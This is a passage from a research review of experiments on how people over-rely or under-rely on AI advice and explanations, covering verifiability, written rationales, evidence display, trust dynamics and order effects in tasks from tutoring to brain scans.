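Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let people check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld give two examples that both use highlighted text. In one, the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a passage in a trusted source that names Ulm, which is enough to confirm the answer. In the other, the AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. To discover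 this, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

A small change to the question can also change what an explanation needs to show. If the task were to find which of three exits is closest, a valid path to one of them would do little to verify the answer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each one. Similarly, people answering logic questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment did best with explanations that covered every option.

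To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and classify each explanation by whether it let people verify the AI's answer. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone in all five cases where the explanation allowed this, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people also did better than either alone when they saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without an explanation.

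The match may be this close partly because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they count written rationales for logic questions as impossible to verify, yet Cohen and colleagues' participants used such rationales to outscore the model. A fairer test would have people rate how checkable each explanation is before they know how well it worked.

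Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree, which brings their theory close to Vasconcelos and colleagues'. An uncheckable explanation is then one that leaves the answer extremely slow and difficult to check. The theories differ mainly in which other factors they include. Verifiability is about whether an explanation lets people check the answer, so it can't by itself explain why a larger bonus reduced over-reliance on the same mazes with the same kind of help.

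### Weak hunches and plausible reasons

When people can't check an answer, they have to compare the AI's reasons with their own sense of the case. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they did this. Half predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then again with an AI, which was wrong on six. They saw feature weights for half of the cases, and for the other half they saw the two most similar cases in the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

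Participants overruled the AI mainly because they had a strong hunch about the answer, disagreed with how the AI had weighed the facts, or saw a sign that its prediction was unreliable. One participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay ignored the AI's prediction about a driver. People with weaker hunches studied the explanations more closely and tended to defer to the AI if they found nothing wrong.

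When shown feature weights, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, usually the AI's, in 18 of 31 cases. Their comments suggest that persuasion was only part of the reason. In eight of the 18, they said their own hunch was weak. In six they agreed with the explanation, and in four they disagreed with it but followed the AI anyway. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less".

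When people were shown similar cases, they kept their right answer more often, 24 times out of 38. The reason seems to be the AI's record on those similar cases. When the AI was wrong about the current case and both similar ones, participants gave the right answer 20 times out of 23. When it was wrong about the current case but not both similar ones, they did so only 14 times out of 55. In the study, whenever the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, it was also wrong about the current one.

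These counts are small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Chen, Liao and colleagues also had no condition in which people saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so their results can show that similar cases worked better than feature weights, but not that feature weights were worse than no explanation.

In a tutoring experiment, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues did test AI answers without explanations. They asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. Each person judged 20 cases in each of five conditions. GPT-4 supplied the answers, and the researchers selected cases so that it was wrong on four of every 20. The table averages the results for tutors and non-tutors.

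| What people saw | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| AI's answer | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Answer and highlighting | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Answer and written reasoning | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Answer, highlighting and reasoning | 78% | 12% | 75% |

Written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance (p = .004 for both). In the two conditions with reasoning, people agreed with wrong answers about six percentage points more often, and with right answers about three points more often, than in the two without it. The reasoning made people more willing to agree but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting changed over-reliance by only about one point on average, and neither kind of explanation significantly affected accuracy.

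People without the AI got 53% of the hard cases wrong, so most of the errors counted as over-reliance would have happened anyway. Seeing the AI's wrong answer raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points, three times as much as seeing its reasoning did.

These people spent about 11 seconds on each case with written reasoning and about six with the answer alone, so they don't seem to have ignored the explanations to save time. If they used the extra time to read, the reasoning persuaded them more often than it helped them notice a mistake. That suggests persuasion rather than lack of effort, though they may have skimmed the text and decided it looked reasonable. The experiment included only four wrong answers per condition and one kind of task.

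Marusich and colleagues did not find that more persuasive prose caused more over-reliance, although such an increase might be expected if plausible prose is a cause. Perhaps a neutral rationale already has most of the persuasive effect.

### Making the reader do some of the work

Designers can try to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking them to decide first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such designs cognitive forcing. Its 199 participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Vasconcelos and colleagues see forcing as a way to make unthinking acceptance harder, and say these designs also made people rely less on right answers.

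A gentler version is to give only part of the explanation and leave the reader to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

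People accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewest with full explanations. This fits well with the idea that people accept wrong answers because checking them takes effort. If the main problem were that full explanations let people stop thinking, partial explanations should have worked best.

In both tasks, people could check the answers by adding up the lengths along a path or looking at a corrected word. Partial explanations might work better than full ones when the full explanation is plausible and can't be checked, but these experiments don't test that. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for a similar difference in their large mazes and found none.

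### Evidence in place of a rationale

A system can also show people the documents behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to fact-check eight claims with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. Everyone could open two documents on the same screen. One group also saw a rationale for the model's verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and a certainty score. For each claim, participants chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research.

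| Shown with the documents | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Rationale for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, and they were almost equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones (d′ was about 1 in each). Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have the evidence at hand. They may be right, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that having it prevented over-reliance. "Do more research" was also an easy option, and people chose it for more than a quarter of the right verdicts.

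Jain and colleagues' experiment came closer to comparing evidence with a rationale, because some participants saw only quotations. Only that format significantly improved on people's unaided accuracy.

Warren and colleagues found that people looked at less of the evidence when they were given rationales. This did no measurable harm in this study, perhaps because the rationales summarised the documents well enough. It could do harm if a rationale misrepresents a document that nobody opens.

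People seem to check sources much more when checking is easy. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people followed links to sources only 22–28% of the time. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, the documents were one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three people never opened any. The experiments differ in other ways, so convenience may not explain the whole difference.

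Evidence can also mislead people. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, so some participants judged the documents by their style and took statistics as a sign of credibility, even though statistics can be made up.

### Which format makes mistakes easiest to find?

Many systems now show some form of the model's reasoning, and designers must choose a format for it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, September 2026) compared six formats. The researchers recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning for 27 problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering, and the researchers kept only problems that it had solved correctly in every format. They then added one mistake to some of the reasoning.

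In the part of the experiment about errors, each participant saw one problem in all six formats and marked the step where the reasoning went wrong, if it did. A false alarm means reporting a mistake in correct reasoning.

| Format | False alarms | Planted mistakes located | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
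| Most common answer from five attempts, with one attempt's reasoning | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

Plain step-by-step reasoning had the best results on both measures. People most often preferred a plan followed by its execution, but they found little more than half of the mistakes in that format. A designer who relied on people's preferences would therefore have made a worse choice, as happened with Ardent's volunteers and with Shu and colleagues' hints.

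The differences in false alarms are not reliable, because each person saw each format only once in this part, and the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% match counts of just 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The differences in locating mistakes are larger, but the comparison is uneven because Lim and colleagues planted mistakes in factual questions for only two of the formats (the smaller questions and the template). Seeing the same problem six times will also have made mistakes easier to spot than in normal use.

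The experiment measured whether people could find a faulty step when told to look for mistakes, not whether they would accept a wrong answer. The results suggest which format makes checking easier, but not how many readers would check without being told to.

### Telling the causes apart

The effort needed to check an explanation accounts for a wide range of results. Explanations helped in large mazes, where they made checking much easier, and in de Jong and colleagues' tasks. They did not help when they took a lot of work to check, as with written directions, or when they could not settle the answer, as with Marusich and colleagues' predictions about income and school results. Fok and Weld's argument also fits if explanations that cannot be checked are counted as requiring the most effort.

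In the tutoring experiment, people accepted more wrong answers when they saw an explanation they couldn't check than when they saw only the answer. The effort of checking can't explain this by itself, because people who ignored the explanation would have accepted the same number either way. Something in the written reasoning must have influenced them, whether its content or just the fact that the AI could give reasons. The written maze directions had no such effect, which counts against the idea that any explanation increases over-reliance, although a list of turns gives a reader no argument to agree with.

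An experiment could separate these causes by asking people questions about a document too long to search in the time allowed, and pairing the same right and wrong answers with different explanations. Some people would see the passage that settles the question, and others would see a fluent argument of the same length that leaves out that passage. Each group would work for both a small and a large bonus, and a control group would see only the answers.

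If effort is the main problem, the larger bonus should reduce over-reliance among people who see the passage. If the main problem is that there is nothing to check, the bonus should make readers of the argument slower but no better at catching errors. If persuasion is the main problem, readers of the argument should accept more wrong answers than the control group, even when they are well paid and read every word.

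## Why do people ignore a model that is right?

People who decide before seeing a model's answer often reject it even when it is right. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces or endoscopy images. Each person recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. When the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs, people kept their own 72% of the time. They stuck with a wrong diagnosis nearly twice as often as they switched to a right one, although the AI was right about 80% of the time in most of the experiments.

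The 12 radiologists who read knee scans switched in 13% of disagreements, and the seven orthopaedic specialists who read spinal X-rays switched in 44%. Overall, though, the results are close to what Berger and colleagues found in their ten datasets, where people adopted only about a third of the model's good corrections.

### The cost on brain scans

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) found that under-reliance can do more damage than over-reliance. For *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, they asked 125 clinicians from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each clinician read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI's verdict, and once with the verdict plus annotations on the scan.

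*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial from *The Lancet Digital Health* that is almost certainly the published version of this one, because it matches in size and design. Fifty participants were radiologists, and the other 75 were trainees or doctors from other fields. The AI was right on 80% of the scans.

Clinicians' performance suffered more from rejecting right advice than from following wrong advice. Yesil doesn't give the size of the difference, and part of it may arise because the AI was right on 40 of the 50 scans and wrong on only 10, which left more chances to reject right advice. Suppose a clinician rejects 10% of the right verdicts and follows 30% of the wrong ones. That makes four errors from under-reliance and three from over-reliance, even though the clinician is three times as likely to make an error when the AI is wrong.

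Gaube and colleagues found that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. This fits the idea that explanations help when people can check them, because an annotation shows the clinician where to look. When the annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). Someone who would get 80% of those scans right alone would get about 88% right with the advice. The estimate includes the benefit of the AI's verdict as well as the annotation, and it excludes scans on which the AI was wrong.

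Explanations can also reduce under-reliance just by making people agree with the AI more often. Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students 15 diagnostic decisions each. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If those effects were the same for every model, explanations would raise overall accuracy with any model that is right more than about 52% of the time, and by 2.5 points with one that is right 80% of the time. Explanations can therefore be worth showing even if they don't help people tell right advice from wrong, provided the model is good and its mistakes are not especially dangerous.

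### Confidence in one's own answer

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that people who feel sure of their own skill may seek and use less AI advice, even from a reliable system. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the people most confident in their first answer were also less than half as likely to change it as the least confident.

Keeping a confident answer makes sense if confident answers are usually right, but people may also become attached to an answer because they have worked on it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a 2025 paper by Spillner and colleagues, analysed 283 people who answered a student drop-out task before and after seeing the AI's prediction. Those who had taken longer over their first answer were less likely to change it, even though first answers were right about 65% of the time however long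 people took.

Confidence can't explain all under-reliance, though. In the brain-scan experiment, clinicians who rejected correct advice tended to be very unsure. Difficult scans probably caused both the doubt and the errors. A clinician who can't see a faint bleed may doubt their own reading but still not want to report one they can't find.

### Distrust after mistakes

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured how people's trust in an AI affected their next decision. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

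When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. Trust may not have caused these differences, because sceptical people may both report low trust and keep their own answers.

People's trust partly followed the AI's recent performance. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with a running score of its right and wrong answers. That score can fall by chance. An AI that is right 71% of the time, like one of those in the experiment, has about a 40% chance of making three mistakes in a row somewhere in 30 problems. Someone who loses trust after such a run may reject good advice, and an early run may do lasting harm.

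### Right answers with odd explanations

A model can give the right answer and a strange explanation. For example, a heatmap for a correct pneumonia diagnosis might highlight the edge of the film as well as the diseased lung. A doctor may conclude that the model misread the image and reject the diagnosis.

There is little direct evidence on how often people ignore a model that is right. In the experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues, one of the main reasons people gave for overruling the AI was that they disagreed with how it had weighed the facts. A model can reach a correct prediction from weak evidence, so people could be right about the weighing and still get the answer wrong.

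By the odds rule, a strange explanation is a reason for doubt only if strange explanations are more common with wrong answers than with right ones. Readers rarely know whether this is true, because they would need to have seen many of the model's explanations and learned afterwards whether its answers were right.

### Explanations that people don't read

Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations to filter out people who weren't taking the task seriously. It told the reader to choose the wrong option, against both the student's data and the AI's suggestion. Of the people who saw this test and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed it.

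In 44.8% of cases, people made their final decision less than five seconds after seeing the AI's suggestion. Those who took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, so the quick decisions were not careless. The slower decisions may have involved harder cases.

The hidden test exaggerates the problem because it came with the easiest student in the set. Everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed with it, so nobody had much reason to read on. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They seem to have saved their attention for cases where the explanation might change their answer.

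The 87% figure is therefore a poor measure of under-reliance, which happens only when people and the model disagree. In those cases, people switched 48% of the time when the model was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they rejected about half of its correct advice.

Spending longer on explanations might make people switch more, but not necessarily at the right times. Text explanations, which people spent longest on, made the odds of switching about 6.5 times as high for people with no experience of AI (with a wide 95% interval from 2.0 to 21.7). These people followed the AI 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. People with experience of AI followed it 51.1% and 36.9% of the time, so they under-relied more but were better at telling when the AI was right. The comparison with people who saw no explanation is rough, because the researchers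 ran the text version in a later round with a different AI.

People may also never see the advice, as happened in Kokje and colleagues' experiment when they had to ask for it. Fatigue can have the same effect in a hospital. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which exhausted emergency doctors stopped opening an accurate AI's output, so a better explanation could not have helped them.

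### Explaining only when trust is low or high

Srinivasan and Thomason used people's trust ratings to decide when to show an explanation. If the latest rating was 4 or lower, people also saw a supporting explanation, three or four sentences arguing for the AI's answer. If it was 9 or 10, they saw an opposing explanation, one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For ratings in between, they saw only the answer and the AI's confidence.

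They tested this with groups of 30 people answering science questions with two options and groups of 20 doctors making medical diagnoses with four. Each effect in the table is the difference from people with similar trust who saw no explanations, counting only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first.

| Explanation | Shown at a trust rating of | Effect on reliance | Effect on final accuracy |
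|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0 to 4 | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Opposing | 9 or 10 | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |

The ranges cover the different tasks and AIs, and the paper doesn't say whether the changes are percentage points or proportions. Using both kinds of explanation in the same session gave better overall accuracy than using either alone.

In another experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Half of them got explanations timed according to how much they trusted the model, and the other half got none. When trust was low, the group with explanations rejected 44.4% of the model's right answers, compared with 65.1% for the other group. When trust was high, the group with explanations accepted 42.4% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 56.4%. Across both situations, people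 with explanations answered 67.8% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% for those without.

**Always showing explanations** worked less well. Doctors who saw supporting explanations every time were less accurate than doctors who saw none. On science questions with an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, people with low trust rejected more right answers than they did without explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect these people stopped believing the explanations after seeing so many misleading ones. Opposing explanations also helped less when people saw them every time. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust who always saw them did worse than those who saw none.

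These comparisons favour timed explanations but aren't conclusive. Srinivasan and Thomason tested for significant differences only between timed explanations and no explanations, not between timed and constant ones. Constant explanations can also change people's trust, so those who end up with low trust after seeing many explanations may differ from those who reach it without any. The samples were also small, and in most conditions fewer than ten people had enough low-trust or high-trust cases for the researchers to calculate individual rates.

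The improvement may have come from a forced wait rather than from the explanations. People had to wait 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared before they could decide, while the group without explanations did not. When trust was high, a forced ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance without any explanation. When trust was low, the researchers tried only a message before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking, and it had little effect. A pause after the advice might have worked better.

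The explanations could have helped without making people better at telling right advice from wrong. GPT-4o wrote a convincing case for each option on request, so wrong answers came with arguments too. But people with low trust were rejecting so much advice that making them more willing to accept any advice could still improve their decisions. Suppose someone's d′ stays at 0.8 while their criterion c moves from 0.8, which is very sceptical, to 0. Their under-reliance falls from 66% to 34%, and their over-reliance rises from 12% to 34%. Under-reliance falls by more than over-reliance rises, so their decisions improve overall if the model is right in half of their disagreements with it.

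A real system would need an estimate of how much each person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from the AI's record, its stated confidence and the person's own accuracy. Their best estimate correlated at 0.51 with people's own trust ratings, but no method was good at identifying moments of low or high trust. Asking people directly is simpler, and in a separate check it made little difference to their decisions. But people in these experiments learned the correct answer after every problem, which gave them a basis for their ratings that few doctors or managers would have.

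### When rejecting a right answer is reasonable

People don't know whether the model is right when they decide, so some rejections that look like mistakes afterwards were sensible at the time. Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree on 380 questions out of 1,000. Suppose also that 20% of the model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones come with an explanation that looks odd.

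| In the 380 disagreements | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks odd | 48 | 84 |
| Explanation looks sound | 192 | 56 |

The person should keep their own answer when the explanation looks odd and switch when it looks sound. This gives 276 right decisions, the most anyone could make with only this information. But an experimenter who scores the decisions afterwards will find that the person rejected 48 of the model's 240 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 20%. Always switching would reduce that rate to zero but give only 240 right decisions.

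Guo, Hullman and their colleagues' argument about over-reliance therefore applies to under-reliance too, but it doesn't excuse every rejection. Someone who knows both track records in this example and sees a sound explanation should switch, and refusing is a mistake even if the model turns out to be wrong.

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with the overconfident AI, people often had good reason to keep their own answers. The AI was right 64% of the time, and people were right about 67% of the time without help. If their errors were unrelated, the AI was right in about 47% of disagreements. The researchers still counted every rejection of a correct AI answer as under-reliance. The rise in people's final accuracy when they saw timed explanations is better evidence that some of those rejections were avoidable.

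Experimenters can make the counts fairer by recording what each person knew, such as the model's track record, and whether they opened the explanation. They can then compare people with the best rule that uses the same information, as in the table.

Scores that combine both kinds of error can also be misleading. Srinivasan and Thomason add the under-reliance rate to the over-reliance rate, which weights the two equally regardless of how many cases each covers. On the brain scans, one percentage point of under-reliance would represent four times as many errors as one point of over-reliance. When the person and the AI are both right from the start, Cabitza and colleagues' score for appropriate reliance counts the case as a success only if the person becomes more confident, so someone who was already certain gets no credit.

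Srinivasan and Thomason themselves suggest weighting the two kinds of inappropriate reliance by their consequences.

Courts may also judge rejections with hindsight. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's answer could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. In the example above, a doctor who followed the best available rule would still reject a right answer 48 times. Fear of being sued over those cases could lead the doctor to accept the 84 wrong answers whose explanations looked odd.

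## How does trust change over many explained decisions?

People who use one model for many decisions judge each new answer partly by their opinion of the earlier ones. The order of good and bad answers may therefore affect how much they trust the model, even when its overall record is the same. Explanations might weaken this effect by showing people where the model goes wrong, or strengthen it by making the early answers more convincing.

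### First impressions

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested how the order of right and wrong answers affects trust. They showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. Each photograph came with a name, supposedly from an AI, and highlighting on the parts of the animal that supported it. An entomologist had prepared both, and only 19 of the 40 names were right. Some participants saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong names first. Participants had to judge for themselves which names were right, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

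Whether people saw the system's correct names or its mistakes first made no significant difference to the trust of novices, most of whom studied computing. They overestimated the system's accuracy either way, probably because they couldn't spot many of its mistakes. The order strongly affected the trust of people with at least a year of university courses in entomology. Those who saw correct names first began with high trust and lost it when they saw mistakes, while those who saw mistakes first began with low trust and gained little. In the first group, 21 of 28 people said their trust had fallen, but only 8 of 27 in the second said it had risen. One participant noticed that the system had improved but found its earlier mistakes "too scandalous".

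Even a perfectly fair observer would have shown part of this difference. The table gives the share of names that had been right so far.

| Photographs seen | Right names first | Wrong names first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 30 | 63% | 30% |
| 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

If people's trust simply followed this running score, their average trust over the session would be far higher when the right names came first, so the large difference in average trust that Nourani and colleagues report is not evidence of bias. Two of their other results are better evidence of bias. Everyone had seen the same 40 names by the end, but among experienced people, those who had seen the right ones first still gave a significantly higher estimate of the system's accuracy. Trust also fell much further in one group than it rose in the other, although the running score changed by a similar amount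 in both.

This experiment measured attitudes rather than decisions. An expert has little reason to rely on a system that is wrong more than half the time, so these people would have lost nothing by continuing to distrust it.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, used a task in which the model could help. They asked 110 students to check whether a kitchen's staff were following its rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students searched 30 cooking videos with a model that recognised actions, objects and places. It recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Four of the rules depended on things it recognised well and four on things it recognised badly. About half of the students started with the first four rules, and the rest started with the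 other four. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the parts of the video the model had used, what it had detected and how confident it was.

Students who saw the model's strengths first got more of the rules wrong, by about half a standard deviation. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Nourani and colleagues conclude that people relied too much on the model after a good first impression and relied on themselves after a bad one.

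Explanations did not significantly reduce errors or weaken the effect of order, but they made people surer that they understood the model. The students were right about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, when they predicted whether the model would match particular video frames to a search. Those who had seen explanations were more confident, much like the people in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

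It is less certain that over-reliance caused the extra errors. Most people worked down the list of rules in order, so those who began with the model's strengths reached its weaknesses last, when they may have been tired or bored. The paper counts errors across all the rules together, and either a good first impression or fading attention could have produced that total.

### When people correct the model as they go

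First impressions could do more damage if people's reactions also train the model. In explanatory interactive learning, people correct a model's explanations and developers use the corrections to improve the model. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with a total of 713 people to test whether order affects the quality of those corrections.

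Participants saw blurred photographs that each contained a face, with a box marking where a fictitious model had supposedly found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 boxes, 60% of which were right. For one group, the model's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. In the second experiment, 354 people judged two sets of 40. The model was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the first set, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone they were updating the model, and all three groups saw the same second set, where it was right 60% of the time.

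Order made very little difference. In the first experiment, all three groups placed their boxes about equally well, and their average ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical. In the second experiment, average agreement with the model in the second set was between 61% and 63% in every group, whatever people had seen before.

In the first experiment, seeing most of the errors early had its clearest effect on agreement with wrong boxes on the hardest photographs. Pesenti and colleagues measured agreement by how much of the model's box the participant's final box covered. People who saw most of the errors early scored 19%, compared with 24% in each of the other groups. Half of the wrong boxes already covered a quarter of the right area, so someone who corrected every box perfectly would still score 12.5%. Measured from that baseline, early errors reduced agreement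 from 11.5 points to 6.5, a larger proportional drop than in the raw scores. On easy photographs, all the groups scored between 13% and 15%, so they were correcting nearly every mistake and a first impression could make little difference.

Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant problem for this way of training models. Each group had about 120 people, so the evidence is good for tasks like theirs. But their task differed from the earlier ones in ways that would weaken the effect of a first impression.

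In the kitchen experiment, people checked an answer by opening videos one by one and chose how many to open, so someone who already thought well of the model could stop early. In the face task, everyone saw the evidence and was asked to act on it every time. Before the second set of faces, people were also told that the model had changed, which gave them a reason to judge it afresh. In the insect experiment, people only rated the system, and its accuracy changed much more, from no correct names in the first half to 95% in the second.

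The choice of measure explains less of the difference between the studies. The insect experiment recorded only opinions, while Pesenti and colleagues recorded both opinions and box positions, which show what people did in each case. They found no effect of order on either.

First impressions seem to matter most when people can recognise some of a model's mistakes but can't or don't check its current answer. Novices looking at insects missed too many errors to form a bad impression, while people looking at easy faces could check every box themselves. This fits the odds rule, since a belief about the model's general quality should count for more when evidence about the current case is weak.

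### Explanations that change over time

A model's explanations can change as it learns, even when its answers don't show the change. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, the paper that introduced explanatory interactive learning, Teso and Kersting (2018) asked 17 students for their views on this. The students watched a model learn to classify black-and-white images of three by three pixels. They knew the correct rule, that an image is positive if both top corners are white.

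Participants went through the same five rounds of learning three times. The machine was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. The first time, participants saw no explanations. The second time, highlighting marked the two pixels that most influenced the machine's answers, which were the two top corners from the fourth round on. The third time, the highlighting never settled on the corners.

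| Students who answered yes, out of 17 | No explanations | Explanations settle on the rule | Explanations never settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Students' belief that the machine had learned the right rule rose from 35% to 65% when its explanations came to match that rule, and fell to 12% when they didn't. The machine's answers were the same in both cases, so the students were responding to the explanations. Unlike explanations that simply make people agree more, these could raise or lower trust, probably because the students knew the rule and could compare the highlighting with it.

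The sample was tiny, and students who saw the same images three times could easily guess what the researchers wanted to know. The highlighting was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because it showed which pixels the machine used but not how it used them. A machine that looked for one white corner instead of two might have highlighted the same pair, so it was sensible to want to check ten more images. Fewer students wanted to when the explanations looked wrong, apparently because they had already made up their minds.

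People who use a finished product may see its explanations change suddenly after an update. Wang and Yin (2023) studied this effect in *Watch Out for Updates*. In three experiments, with 361, 394 and 412 people, participants made 15 decisions with a model, heard that it was being updated, and made 15 more. In the second half, the model's predictions were the same for everybody and only its explanations differed. Each explanation named the two facts that counted most towards the prediction. The explanations stayed the same for one group, changed partly for another, and changed almost completely for the third.

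The first experiment was about which mushrooms are poisonous, a subject most people have few opinions about. Changing the explanations had no reliable effect on how much participants trusted the model or how often they agreed with it.

The other two experiments were about which borrowers would fail to repay a loan. A pilot survey of 184 people had shown which facts most people consider relevant, such as income and credit score, and which they don't, such as the month the loan was issued. In one experiment the explanations began with irrelevant facts and moved to relevant ones, and in the other the order was reversed.

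When the explanations changed almost completely, stated trust rose by about 0.27 standard deviations if the new facts seemed more relevant and fell by about 0.20 if they seemed less relevant, though both 95% intervals just include zero. The effects were clearer, at about half a standard deviation in each direction, among people who had shown in a short quiz that they understood how the first version worked. This suggests that people need to have learned the old pattern for a new one to affect their trust.

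The change did not reliably affect how often people's final decisions matched the model's predictions in any of the three experiments. This measure is rather insensitive, because it includes cases where the person would have given the model's answer anyway. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about timing explanations by people's trust ratings, as Srinivasan and Thomason did, because those ratings can change without a change in behaviour.

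Wang and Yin also found that the more people noticed the explanations changing, the more accurate they thought the updated model was. The participants weren't told which answers were right, so they may have assumed that a bigger change meant a bigger improvement. A company could exploit this assumption by giving an unchanged model new explanations.

### Do long series make people careless?

Experiments on AI advice often give people dozens of similar cases in one sitting. Participants may grow complacent and stop paying attention because the system usually works. Some of the over-reliance that researchers report could therefore come from the length of the experiment.

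Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), a study from Munich, noted that participants in the earlier experiments they listed as finding over-reliance did between 20 and 50 tasks each. They then gave 47 people 50 short biographies and asked them to pick the profession of the person in each one from five options, with a model's prediction on screen. They arranged the biographies in ten blocks of five, with one wrong prediction per block, to track over-reliance over the series. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. About half of all participants saw highlighted words as explanations.

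People who did everything in one session accepted about 47% of the wrong predictions in the first block and 60% in the last, according to the line Zhang and colleagues fitted to the results. Participants' time on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

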